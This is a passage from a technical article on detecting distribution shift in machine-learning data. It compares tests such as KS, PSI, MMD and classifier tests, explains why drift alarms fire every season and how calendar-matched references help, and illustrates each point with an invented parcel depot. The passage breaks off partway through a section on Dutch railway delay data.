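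| Value used for an empty share | PSI when 5% of new days exceed 12,000 parcels | PSI when all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 9.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.19 | 13.8 |
| 0.01% | 0.31 | 18.4 |

In the middle column, the same 5% of days can stay far below the alarm threshold or clearly exceed it, depending on a software setting that few users check.

Analysts can avoid the empty reference bin by choosing ten bins that each hold a tenth of the training days. The top bin then contains every day with more than about 10,700 parcels. All of December falls into it, but so would a month with 10,900 parcels every day. The PSI would be the same for both, so it would not reveal the support gap.

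PSI also behaves differently from the KS test as samples grow. For two samples from the same distribution, with n and m records and B bins, it averages roughly (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m). With ten bins, 50 new records and a very large reference, the average is 0.18. With 100,000 records on each side, it is close to zero, so trivial differences no longer trigger an alarm, but some larger ones don't either. For example, if large parcels rise from 10% to 15% of the total and small ones fall from 50% to 45%, the PSI is only 0.026.

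The KS statistic for that change is 0.05, which is not significant with 1,000 records from each period but is highly significant with 100,000. The chi-squared test is more suitable for categories such as these. It adds up (O − E)²/E over all the cells of the table, where O is the observed count in a cell and E is the count expected if both periods had the same shares. With 1,000 parcels from each period, it gives 12.6, about twice its 5% threshold of 6.0.

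### Tests on whole records

A file with many columns needs many such tests. At the 5% level, testing 14 unrelated columns would produce at least one false alarm in about half of all comparisons. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) adjusts its column-by-column tests with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of columns. The correction reduces false alarms but makes the tests miss more real shifts.

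No correction helps when only the relationship between columns changes. Suppose that in both months half of the depot's parcels are heavy and half go to businesses. In March every heavy parcel goes to a business and every light one to a home, while in December the heavy parcels go to homes and the light ones to businesses. Each column has the same distribution in both months, so KS, PSI and chi-squared are all zero, even though no December parcel has the same combination of weight and destination as any March parcel.

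Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It needs a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of two records, usually from 1 for identical records down towards 0 for very different ones. Rabanser and colleagues use exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the records and σ is set to the median distance in the pooled data. The statistic combines three averages:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

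In the parcel example, suppose similarity is 1 for two parcels of the same kind, 0.5 if they differ in one column and 0.25 if they differ in both. Within March, half of all pairs match and half differ in both columns, so the average similarity is 0.625. December has the same average. Every March parcel differs from every December parcel in exactly one column, so the average between the months is 0.5. MMD² is 0.625 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.25. It would be zero if the parcels had not changed between the months.

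To obtain a p-value, the software shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times, recalculates MMD² each time and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original. Each calculation compares about 2 million pairs of records when each side has 1,000 records, and about 20 billion when each side has 100,000. The result also depends on the kernel. If the columns are not on a common scale, those with the largest numbers dominate the distances.

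Analysts can also train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. They label the old records 0 and the new ones 1, train the classifier on half of the data and measure its accuracy on the other half. If the distributions are the same, accuracy should be about 50%. With 1,000 held-out records, divided equally between old and new, an accuracy above about 53.1% is significant, and with 100,000 the threshold falls to about 50.3%.

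The result depends on the type of classifier. In the example above, a decision tree would separate March's parcels from December's perfectly, while a logistic regression on weight and destination would do no better than chance, because neither column is informative by itself. A classifier can also separate the months using any column that rises with time, such as a date or tracking number, so analysts need to remove these columns first. The test can also help analysts find the records that look least like the old ones.

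### Tests on the model's outputs

Analysts can also compare the model's predictions. They run the model on both sets of inputs and apply a KS test to the scores or a chi-squared test to the predicted categories. This reduces hundreds of columns to a few numbers. Rabanser and colleagues cite a theoretical justification by Lipton, Wang and Smola. Under label shift, a change in the data always changes the distribution of the predictions if the classifier's pattern of errors meets a mathematical condition.

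With a support gap, collecting more records does not guarantee that the test will detect the shift. The depot's spring-trained model predicts 2% at every volume, so its outputs are the same in December as in March, and D is zero however many records the analysts collect. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reducing data to a model's outputs can hide a shift, but speculate that such cases are "exceedingly unlikely" unless someone constructs them on purpose. Seasonal data from a narrow window can produce such a case unintentionally, because a model cannot learn an effect that is absent from its training data.

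Testing a neural network's embeddings, the internal numbers from which it computes a score, is a compromise between testing the raw inputs and testing the final score. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies MMD to a model's embeddings and the KS test to its scores. The embeddings can change while the distribution of scores stays the same, but they can still omit whatever the network learned to ignore.

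| Test | Result for the depot's volumes, spring against December | Changes it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| KS | 1, the maximum | Changed relations between columns |
| PSI | 9 to 18 with two bins, depending on the setting for empty bins | Changed relations between columns; movement within a bin |
| MMD | Above zero, by an amount that depends on the kernel | Differences that the kernel does not register |
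| Classifier | 100% accuracy for a decision tree | Differences beyond that type of classifier |
| KS on the model's predictions | 0 | Any change to which the predictions do not respond |

All of these tests miss a pure concept shift unless the analysts include the outcomes in the data.

### How the tests compare in experiments

In an influential early study, Rabanser and colleagues compared distribution-shift tests on two collections of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). They added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed one category or altered images to fool a classifier, then counted how often each test detected the change at the 5% significance level.

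| Test | Shifts detected with 100 images | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on every pixel | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS on the model's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on the pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the model's outputs worked best overall. Testing each column separately did about as well as MMD, which was surprising because the Bonferroni correction is very strict with hundreds of pixels. The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of test. With tests on the model's outputs, 20 images were enough to detect just over half of the large shifts, while detecting small shifts took 10,000.

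The tests found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which the researchers had not altered and which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The classifier's accuracy did not suffer, so the tiny p-value did not measure harm.

Two comparisons from 2026 use tables of business or census data and reach opposite conclusions about MMD. Singh drew daily batches from census records with 14 columns and added 5 to 20 years to people's ages. The KS test detected the change on up to 90% of the affected days and a logistic-regression classifier on up to 46%, while MMD with default settings detected almost nothing. Only the age column had changed, and MMD can easily miss a change in one column out of 14. Singh also lists no rescaling among the preparation steps, so columns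 with large numbers may have masked the change in age.

In the same study, PSI raised false alarms on batches without any shift, and it did so more often when the batches were smaller. With 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days of the simulated month. The average fell to 29 days with 100 records, 12 with 150, 1.6 with 200 and zero with 300. The other tests averaged no more than one false alarm a month, except for the classifier at 50 records, which had three. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the detailed tables show identical counts with and without it for every batch size, so that part of the study is weak evidence.

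Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) found that MMD performed best in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, a study at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. They first repeated part of the *Failing Loudly* experiments and came within 3 to 5 percentage points of the published detection rates on average. They then created an artificial yes-or-no label for each row of a table with 137.5 million rows. From a certain point onwards, they changed the rule behind the label but left the inputs unchanged. They divided the table into 50 consecutive parts and compared each with a fixed reference.

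A faster approximation of MMD, called random Fourier features, turned each record into 200 numbers and compared their averages, so computing time grew only in proportion to the number of records. When the new rule altered 5% to 10% of all labels, this approximation flagged 80% of the affected parts and 3% of the others. When the rule altered less than 0.6% of labels, the approximation flagged none of the affected parts.

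Column-by-column KS tests raised an alarm on all 50 parts, both before and after the change. Two columns of identification numbers caused the alarms, because their distribution differed between the first rows of the reference and the first rows of each part. This difference was real but of no interest, and it produced a D of about 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the label that had really changed. Pullu and colleagues did not establish whether the fault lay in the identification numbers themselves or in how the samples were taken.

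Every test in the study received the label along with the inputs, so the study does not show that MMD can detect a change in P(y | x) from inputs alone. Because the inputs were unchanged, a test without the label would have had no change to detect. Pullu and colleagues ran each scenario only once, and the 3% figure includes some of the data used to set the alarm threshold.

The two results are compatible because Singh shifted a single column, while Pullu and colleagues changed how a label depended on other columns. Hinder and colleagues also found that column-by-column KS tests performed close to chance when only the correlation between columns changed, and that kernel tests did better. A seasonal shift in parcel volume affects a single column, as in Singh's experiment, so a KS test on volume, or a check of its range, would work better for the depot than MMD on dozens of columns.

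### Maps of the distance between time slices

Comparing spring data with December data can show that they differ, but not that the difference is seasonal. Hinder and colleagues prove that drift occurs if and only if the data and the time of recording are statistically dependent. To identify a seasonal pattern, analysts therefore need to know how the data depend on time, particularly whether they become similar again after a fixed interval.

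Analysts can cut the record into slices, such as days or months, and compute the distance between every pair. Two years of monthly slices give 276 pairs. They then draw a square map with time along both axes and colour each cell by the distance between its two slices. The distance is zero along the main diagonal, where each slice meets itself. If the data follow a cycle, slices a whole period apart are similar, which produces stripes parallel to the diagonal. If there is a trend, slices grow less similar as the time between them increases, so the distances rise away from the diagonal. A one-off break divides the map into blocks, because slices on the same side of the break are more alike than slices on opposite sides.

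The pattern follows from a simple model. Suppose average volume is a wave with amplitude A and period P, plus steady growth of b per unit of time. For two slices separated by a time h, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between their averages, taken over all starting points in the cycle, is

√(2A² sin²(πh/P) + b²h²)

Whenever h is a whole number of periods, the sine is zero and only the growth term remains. For a yearly wave with an amplitude of 3,000 parcels a day and growth of 600 parcels a day per year, the formula gives these distances:

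| Months between slices | Typical distance, in parcels a day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 2,100 |
| 3 | 3,000 |
| 6 | 4,300 |
| 9 | 3,000 |
| 12 | 600 |
| 18 | 4,300 |
| 24 | 1,200 |

The stripes are at 12 and 24 months, and the second is fainter than the first because of two years' growth.

Cai and Ye drew such maps for the eight TabReD datasets, using MMD between dates. All eight showed trends and several cycles. The cooking-time, delivery and route-planning datasets had clear weekly cycles, and the weather dataset had a yearly one. The map for an insurance dataset combined weekly stripes, yearly stripes and fading. The map of a neural network's internal representation of these data showed only a faint grid separating weekdays from weekends.

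The maps use a linear kernel, so MMD is the distance between the two slices' averages. This is quick to compute but does not detect changes in spread. A month in which half the days had 5,000 parcels and half had 15,000 would look identical to one with 10,000 every day.

The dashi library from Fernández-Narro and colleagues offers two kinds of picture. Its "temporal maps" are not distance maps. They have dates on one axis and the values of a variable on the other, with colour for how often each value occurred. A season appears as a band that rises and falls. For distances between slices, dashi mainly uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of

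½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ. An empty bin causes no difficulty, because mᵢ is above zero whenever either share is, and the empty share contributes nothing. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It is 0.46 for the parcel sizes that gave a PSI of 1.29, and 1 for the depot's volumes in spring and December. Like the KS statistic, it stays at 1 however far apart the volumes move.

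dashi plots each time slice of the data as a point in two or three dimensions, places similar slices close together, and joins them in order of time. A seasonal cycle appears as a loop, a trend as a steady path, and a break as a jump. Fernández-Narro and colleagues applied it to the notes from 2.57 million emergency calls recorded in Spain's Valencian Community from 2014 to 2025. They converted the text into numbers with a language model and compared monthly batches. The plot showed a jump at the end of 2014, when the protocols and the storage system changed, and a gradual drift with a marked shift in July 2021. It also separated warm months from cold ones, based only on the wording of the notes.

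Such pictures can be misread, but two full years of monthly data allow a rough significance test. Analysts add up the twelve distances between each month and the same month of the other year. They then rotate the second year by one month, so that January is compared with February and so on, and add up the distances again, repeating this until they have a total for each of the twelve alignments. Rotation keeps neighbouring months together, which matters because they resemble each other even without a season. If the correct alignment gives the smallest total, the p-value is 1/12, or about 8%, so two years of data can never reach the 5% level in this test. With three years there are 144 alignments, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.7%.

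### Maps of less than one cycle

A yearly stripe consists of pairs of slices that are a year apart, so a record shorter than a year contains none. With monthly slices, thirteen months provide one pair and two years provide twelve. Shorter cycles are still visible in a short record. For example, the depot's file from February to April covers more than twelve weeks, which is enough to show clear stripes at seven-day intervals if volume has a weekly pattern.

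The rest of a short map can be misleading. In the table above, the distance grows by about 1,000 parcels a month over the first three months, as it would for a business whose daily volume grew by 12,000 parcels a year, twenty times the true rate. A map of those months would show fading and no yearly stripe, as it would for a pure trend. After about six months, the distances begin to shrink and the far corners of the map start to resemble the diagonal. This suggests a cycle, but a temporary surge that has died down would produce the same pattern.

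If the depot's analysts add December's inputs to the spring file when they arrive, the map gains a separate block, far from everything else. A new customer who permanently doubled the depot's business would produce a similar block. The analysts can begin to use the map to tell the two causes apart once volumes have had time to return to their spring level, and the first yearly stripe appears the following February.

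## Why do drift alarms fire every season, and how can they allow for the calendar?

Few operations can wait two years for a map to show a yearly stripe, so they install a monitoring system instead. Every day or week, the system compares the newest records with a reference window, usually the training data, and raises a drift alarm when the difference passes a threshold. In a seasonal process, this can produce so many alarms that engineers start to ignore them or switch them off, which Singh calls alarm fatigue. The excess alarms usually come from a reference window in the wrong part of the cycle, too many tests, and similarity between neighbouring records.

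### A reference from the wrong part of the cycle

If the reference data come from spring, a drift alarm in December is correct but useless to the depot's manager, who already knows that Christmas is coming. Regular change alone can set off a detector. In *A Hybrid Framework for Real-Time Data Drift and Anomaly Identification* (2025), a detector marked drift onsets in simulated data whose average rose and fell in a repeating wave.

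*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) found similar behaviour in flight records. The study used a Monday and Tuesday as the reference and tested the next five days for a known change that began on Friday. Most detectors also raised an alarm on both Wednesday and Thursday, before the change. Of the detectors that caught the change on Friday, even the best raised an alarm on one of those two earlier days. Two days are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but such alarms are to be expected when the reference covers only two days of the weekly cycle.

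A longer reference doesn't necessarily help. In the same study, the reference for an Australian electricity market covered just over eleven months, yet most combinations of detector and settings flagged every week tested before a known market reform, though there were only about two such weeks. A single week covers a narrower range of conditions than a year. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of an image model trained on day and night pictures. Every batch of night pictures differs from the full training set, so an ordinary drift test raises alarms all night.

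The invented depot has the same problem. Its volume climbs from 8,000 to 11,000 parcels a day between February and April, so every day in February falls below about 9,000, but only a third of the days in the spring file do. The KS statistic D is therefore about 0.67, far above its threshold of 0.29, even if the new February is identical to the one in the file.

### Too many tests

With 50 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm per run is

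1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The Bonferroni correction tests each feature at 0.1%, which brings the chance of a false alarm back to about 5% per run. But a system that runs daily would still raise false alarms on about 18 days a year. Keeping the chance at 5% for the whole year would require testing each feature at a level of 1 in 365,000, and the tests would then miss many real changes.

Repeated tests on overlapping data produce fewer false alarms than the same number of independent tests, but still too many. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, simulated 100 values from an unchanging distribution and tested the average after the 20th value and each later one, 81 times in all. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm was 23%, compared with 98.4% for 81 independent tests. In *Who Drifted* (2026),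 a test on a moving window, repeated at every observation, gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset used to evaluate language models and 67% from another.

Singh's study of false alarms, presented at a 2026 ICLR workshop, simulated this kind of continuous monitoring in 30-day runs with 50 to 500 records a day. It drew the batches at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false.

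Apart from PSI's frequent alarms on small batches, the false-alarm counts are suspiciously low. One test a day with a true 5% false-alarm rate should give 1.5 alarms in 30 days. Testing 14 independent columns a day at that rate, and raising an alarm if any one of them is flagged, should give about 15. The KS test averaged between 0 and 0.4, so Singh's procedure must have been stricter than its stated level. Random batches also have no seasonal pattern, and neighbouring days don't resemble each other, so a real operation would probably have more false alarms.

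### Neighbouring records count for less

Most tests assume that records are independent. Suppose instead that the correlation between records h steps apart is φʰ, as for the depot's late share. The variance of the average of n records is then larger than for independent records by a factor of about

1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = (1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ)

When φ is 0.9, the factor is 19, so 1,900 records carry as much information about the mean as 100 independent ones. A test that ignores this underestimates the standard error by a factor of 4.4, and its nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes about 65%. The loss depends on what the test measures. For normally distributed data, the same 1,900 records carry as much information about the variance as roughly 200 independent ones.

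For the depot's late share, φ is 0.8, so the 89 days in spring give about as much information as ten independent days. Real streams can be even more strongly correlated. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) monitors forecasting models that adapt during use, and neighbouring values in its streams had correlations of 0.88 to 0.98. A detector calibrated for independent data raised an alarm on all 180 streams.

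### What counts as a false alarm

Published false-alarm rates are hard to compare because researchers count differently. Singh counts days with an alarm, while Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues give the share of unchanged batches that a detector flags. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, propose fixed definitions. Each known drift opens a detection window of a set length. The alarm that first catches the drift within this window is a true detection, and further alarms in the same window are repeated alarms. An alarm outside every window is false. The false-alarm rate is

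false alarms ÷ (true detections + false alarms)

This is a share of alarms, not the chance of an alarm on a given day, and repeated alarms don't affect it.

For a seasonal change, the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the window. Suppose the depot's monitor raises an alarm every day in December and the analysts record one drift, on 1 December. A 14-day window gives one true detection, 13 repeated alarms and 17 false ones, a false-alarm rate of 94% when the repeats are excluded. A 31-day window gives a rate of zero. If the manager regards December as normal, all 31 alarms are false. The depot therefore has to decide whether an expected season counts as drift before it compares detectors, since this cannot be decided from a benchmark.

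Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors that monitor a model's errors, using default settings on 16 datasets. None was best on every measure. ADWIN, which adjusts its window length to the data, found the most drifts and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. DDM, which detects rises in the error rate, gave few false alarms but reacted slowly. Yet in *What Changed?* (2026), DDM raised false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried. A detector's results on one benchmark are therefore a poor substitute for testing it on the operation's own records.

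### Matching the reference to the season

The most direct correction is to compare each new month with a season-matched reference, which is data from the same month of earlier years. Analysts line up weekdays and moving holidays such as Easter, and adjust the old volumes for known growth. They then run the same test as before, with a threshold based on how much that month has varied from year to year.

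Suppose the depot has recorded a full year from February to January, and that each day of the second year has 200 more parcels than the same day in the first year. The table shows D for each month of the second year without adjustment for growth, assuming that volumes are spread evenly over each month's range.

| Month of second year | Parcels a day | D against the spring file (alarm above 0.29) | D against the same month a year earlier (alarm above 0.35) |
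|---|---|---|---|
| February | 8,200 to 9,200 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| March | 9,200 to 10,200 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| April | 10,200 to 11,200 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| May to August, each month | 8,700 to 11,200 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| September | 9,200 to 10,200 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| October | 10,200 to 11,200 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| November | 11,200 to 12,200 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| December | 13,200 to 17,200 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| January | 8,200 to 9,200 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

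The spring reference raises an alarm in eight of the twelve months, while the season-matched reference raises none. The analysts could raise the spring threshold to 0.75, which would leave alarms only in November and December. Cobb and Van Looveren describe raising the threshold as a common response, but a less sensitive detector also misses changes that matter.

Now suppose a new customer adds 1,500 parcels a day from October. The spring reference triggers an alarm in October with or without the customer. With the season-matched reference, D jumps from 0.20 to 1, and the alarm reflects the new customer. It then returns every month until the following September, because all the reference months predate the customer. The analysts can stop the repeats by adding 1,500 parcels to each day's volume in the reference months.

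If a drift alarm compares this December with last December and does not fire, that means only that the two months' data are similar. A model trained on the spring file still predicts that 2% of parcels will be late in December.

### What matching costs

The depot needs at least one earlier cycle for comparison, so if it starts recording in February, it has no matched reference for any month until the following February. It needs at least two earlier Decembers to begin estimating how much Decembers normally differ. If Decembers vary at random without a trend, the chance that the newest is the busiest is 1/(Y + 1), where Y is the number of earlier ones. An alarm for a record December would therefore need 19 earlier years to have a false-alarm rate of 5%. With fewer, the analysts have to borrow an estimate of normal variation from similar depots.

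A matched reference can also cause false alarms if it comes from an unusual year. Suppose a strike kept the first December below 10,000 parcels a day. The next normal December would then raise an alarm, with a D of 1. Pooling the strike year with a normal year wouldn't prevent this, because half of the reference would still lie below the new data, giving a D of about 0.5 against a threshold of about 0.30. Comparing the new December with each earlier one separately, and using the smallest distance, would prevent the alarm, but it would also hide a second strike, because the new data would match the first strike year.

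Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems*, measured the effect of matching calendar months in a related task, flagging business customers whose spending has fallen. The usual method compares the six months after a date with the six months before it. At the online marketplace they studied, the share of cases counted as declines ranged from 2.4% for dates in April to 9.3% for dates in October. When they instead compared the later six months with the same months a year earlier, 28–50% of the declines disappeared, as did 37–69% in public data on retail sales, tourism and wholesale orders. The list of accounts for managers to contact shrank from 119 to 79.

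These were training labels, not drift alarms, and a decline that disappears may still have been real. Still, Islam and Mohammed's simulations support the seasonal explanation. As they strengthened the seasonal cycle and changed nothing else, the usual method's rate of false declines rose from below 0.01% to 27.3%, while the matched method's rate stayed at the level of random noise.

They also report two blind spots that apply equally to a matched reference. A customer whose spending fell more than a year ago and then stabilised looks normal. Growth also makes the alarm harder to trigger. If the depot's volume has grown by 20% in a year and the alarm requires a fall to 70% of last year's level, volume must drop 42% from its current level to trigger it.

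### Testing what remains after the season

Analysts can also leave the reference unchanged, estimate the trend and season from complete earlier cycles, subtract both, and test the remainder. For the depot, they should then divide each remainder by the usual spread for its month. October volumes lie within 500 parcels of the October average, but December volumes can differ from the December average by as much as 2,000, so the larger scatter alone could set off an alarm every December.

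A simpler version, seasonal differencing, subtracts the value one period earlier from the current value. *Switching Scheme* (2020) did this for taxi demand, at daily and weekly intervals, before running drift detectors. A permanent change shows up in the differences only for the length of the interval, so the depot's extra 1,500 parcels would appear in weekly differences for seven days and in yearly differences for a year.

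In *Real-time Drift Detection on Time-series Data*, Ramanan, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2021) automated this approach as the Unsupervised Temporal Drift Detector, which needs no outcomes. The program calculates how many times, up to four, it must difference the series (replace each value with its change from the previous one) to make it stationary. It fits a model to calendar categories such as weekdays and holidays, subtracts the fitted pattern and converts the remainder to a z-score, its distance from the average in standard deviations. It then checks whether this score has changed from that of the training data.

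The evidence for this detector is thin. Ramanan and colleagues tested it on artificial data for August to October and treated scores of 0.53 and 0.65 as signs of drift. If these are ordinary z-scores, larger ones would occur by chance about half the time. The researchers report no false-alarm rate, and three months of data cannot show whether the method handles a yearly cycle. The detector also uses changes from one day to the next, so the arrival of the depot's new customer would appear as only a single unusual day.

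### Comparing records with similar context

When the calendar is only a stand-in for weather, workload or product type, analysts can compare new records with old ones from similar conditions, whatever the date. *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes* (Jourdan, 2024), a thesis from the Technical University of Darmstadt, presents a version of this called Localized Reference Drift Detection. It refines the reference data before an ordinary two-sample test, because factory data are neither independent nor identically distributed. The method detected drift reliably in a study of tool wear in milling. In a pigment factory, the data varied so strongly between production batches that Jourdan instead used a passive strategy with automatic retraining.

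In the simplest form of context matching, analysts draw a subsample of old records with the same mix of contexts as the new ones, then run the usual test. Cobb and Van Looveren also developed a more powerful method:

1. Calculate a version of MMD that gives weight only to pairs of records with similar contexts.
2. Train a classifier to estimate, from the context alone, the probability that a record is new.
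3. Relabel every record as old or new at random, using those probabilities, and recalculate the statistic. Repeat this many times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of relabelled results that exceed the original.

The classifier in step 2 keeps the link between context and date. Without it, the shuffled data would have the same mix of night and day pictures on both sides, and a normal night would look unusual. In simulations, narrowing the context slightly made ordinary tests "wildly uncalibrated", while the new method kept its stated false-alarm rate. Subsampling also worked with one context variable but failed in a harder test with six.

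Both versions need old records from the contexts that occur in use. If the context is the month, the depot's spring file has no records to compare with December's. If it is temperature, some days can be compared, because the depot has days between 7 and 9 °C in both spring and autumn. But at 8 °C it handles about 1,000 more parcels in autumn than in spring and uses 50 kWh more electricity for them, so a test that matches only on temperature could report this as drift. Each context variable the analysts add rules out one explanation for an alarm but leaves less data to compare, and matching on both temperature and volume would leave the depot with no comparable days.

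### Shuffling whole blocks

The usual permutation test shuffles individual records, which destroys the correlation between neighbouring records and makes the threshold too low. In block permutation, analysts cut both periods into blocks long enough to outlast most of the correlation, shuffle the labels "old" and "new" among whole blocks, and recalculate the statistic after each shuffle. At the depot, the correlation between days a week apart is still 0.21.

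Longer blocks remove more of the dependence but leave fewer arrangements. Comparing four weeks of December with twelve weeks of spring gives 1,820 arrangements of one-week blocks. Two-week blocks give only 28, so the p-value cannot fall below 3.6%. For a season-matched test, analysts can swap matching weeks between two Decembers. Four weeks give 16 arrangements in mirror-image pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/16, or 12.5%. Block permutation corrects for dependence between days, but it does not make a spring reference suitable for December or make up for missing years of data.

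### Sequential tests

Some methods set thresholds to account for repeated testing. Ackerman and colleagues use change point models, which split the record at every possible date each time a value arrives, run a two-sample test on the parts before and after, and keep the largest difference. The threshold rises over time to keep the chance of a false alarm constant at each step. If that chance is 5%, a false alarm occurs on average every 20 values. If it is 1 in 5,000, a system that receives one value a day has a false alarm about every 14 years.

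An e-process limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. As *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains, each record produces an e-value, a nonnegative number whose expected value, given all earlier records, is at most 1 if nothing has changed. The monitor multiplies these values, so if nothing has changed, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long monitoring lasts. To limit that chance to 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches 20.

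The depot's monitor could multiply its product by 4 on any day in the top 5% for the season and by 0.842 on every other day. The expected value is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, as required. Starting from 1, the product reaches 16 after two top days in a row and 64 after three, which raises an alarm. But after 30 ordinary days the product has fallen to about 0.006, so it then takes six top days in a row to raise an alarm. In *What Changed?*, an e-process gave no false alarms in the tests but took 20% longer to detect changes.

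The condition "given all earlier records" is hard to meet. If daily volumes are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8 between consecutive days, a top day is followed by another about half the time. The expected multiplier after a top day is then about 2.4 instead of 1, so the 5% limit no longer holds.

Han and Qu (2026) found in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* that such a guarantee can fail badly. They tested a related monitor that assumes exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the records carries no information. It raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data that met this condition, but in all 135 runs on real forecasting data to which no change had been added. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, a detector designed to allow for dependence between records did only slightly better, raising alarms on four of five streams.

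Han and Qu therefore recommend checking such monitors on data that contain no change. The depot's analysts could replay their monitor over an earlier year with no known disruption and count the alarms. Replaying only February to April would not test how the monitor behaves in December.

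## Does a detected shift mean that the model fails?

Even a perfectly calibrated drift alarm shows only that the data have changed, but the depot's manager needs to know whether the predictions have become worse. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that engineers often treat input drift as a sign of worse predictions because outcomes arrive late or never, although drift is only weakly correlated with performance. According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of medical systems, most studies detect shifts without assessing their effect on performance.

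### Shift and harm in the invented depot

The invented depot's model, trained on spring data, predicts that 2% of parcels will be late, whatever the volume. These four later months differ in whether volumes have shifted from the reference data and whether the prediction is wrong.

| | Prediction is wrong | Prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| Volumes have shifted | December, with 13,000 to 17,000 parcels a day: 8% late | A very quiet July, with 6,000 to 7,000 parcels a day: 2% late |
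| Volumes have not shifted | Next March, with the usual volumes but too few drivers: 5% late | Next March, with the usual volumes and enough drivers: 2% late |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic D is 1 for both December and the quiet July, because neither month's volumes overlap with the spring file. Both months have a support gap, but only December's does harm. D is close to zero for both versions of March when the analysts use the previous March as the reference, yet one version has more than twice the expected share of late parcels.

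A shift can even improve predictions. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests TabPFN, the model that takes its training records as input, on several shifted datasets. In Adult Income, a set of census records, the inputs changed considerably but accuracy rose.

Whether a shift counts as harmful depends on a threshold. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises a model's average loss too far above its normal level. *When to Trust a PFN* uses a statistical threshold and counts a drop in accuracy as harmful if it exceeds √(ln 20 ÷ N), where N is the number of test records. With 1,280 records, the threshold is 4.8 percentage points. With 100,000 it would be 0.5 points, so a 2-point drop would be benign in the small test and harmful in the large one. The depot would do better to base its threshold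 on how many extra late deliveries it can accept. On a day with 15,000 parcels, each percentage point of lost accuracy means 150 more late deliveries.

### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept shift

If the two versions of March have the same volumes every day, a monitor that uses only volumes receives identical data in both. The model's predictions and confidence scores are also identical, because it calculates them from those volumes. A monitor with a 5% chance of raising an alarm in the normal March therefore has the same chance in the March with too few drivers, and more records would not help it distinguish the two.

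*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this in tests on data from two fields. When only the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, every measure that did not use outcomes stayed exactly the same in every time window.

Detectors that work without outcomes therefore need a further assumption. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), they usually assume that the inputs and their relation to the outcome change together. That may be reasonable when the depot gains a large customer, who might bring both heavier parcels and stricter delivery promises. It fails when drivers leave, because the relation changes while the parcels stay the same.

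Concept shift may be especially common in tabular business data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to missing variables and hidden causes, and contrasts it with images, which people label consistently. Input monitoring that works well on images may therefore not work as well at a depot. Recording more variables can help. If the analysts logged the number of drivers on duty, the March shortage would appear as a shift in the inputs.

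### One month of Dutch train data

Bao, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) measured both input drift and loss of accuracy in *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network*. They trained models on single months and tested them in the same month and in later ones. Their data covered about 84 million station stops by domestic passenger trains over the 72 months from 2019 to 2024. They reduced these to one record a month for each connection between consecutive stops, or about 690 records a month.

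The models had to predict whether a connection was "significantly delayed", meaning that more than 26.29% of its scheduled trains arrived late or were cancelled. This threshold is the median over all months, so half of all records count as delayed. The models used 43 inputs in four groups:

- **Network structure:** for example, the number of connections at a station and the distances to its neighbours.
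- **Traffic weights:** measures of how many trains recently used each connection.
- **Operations:** for example, distance and the mix of intercity and local trains.
- **Weather:** monthly figures for each station, such as temperature, rain and wind.

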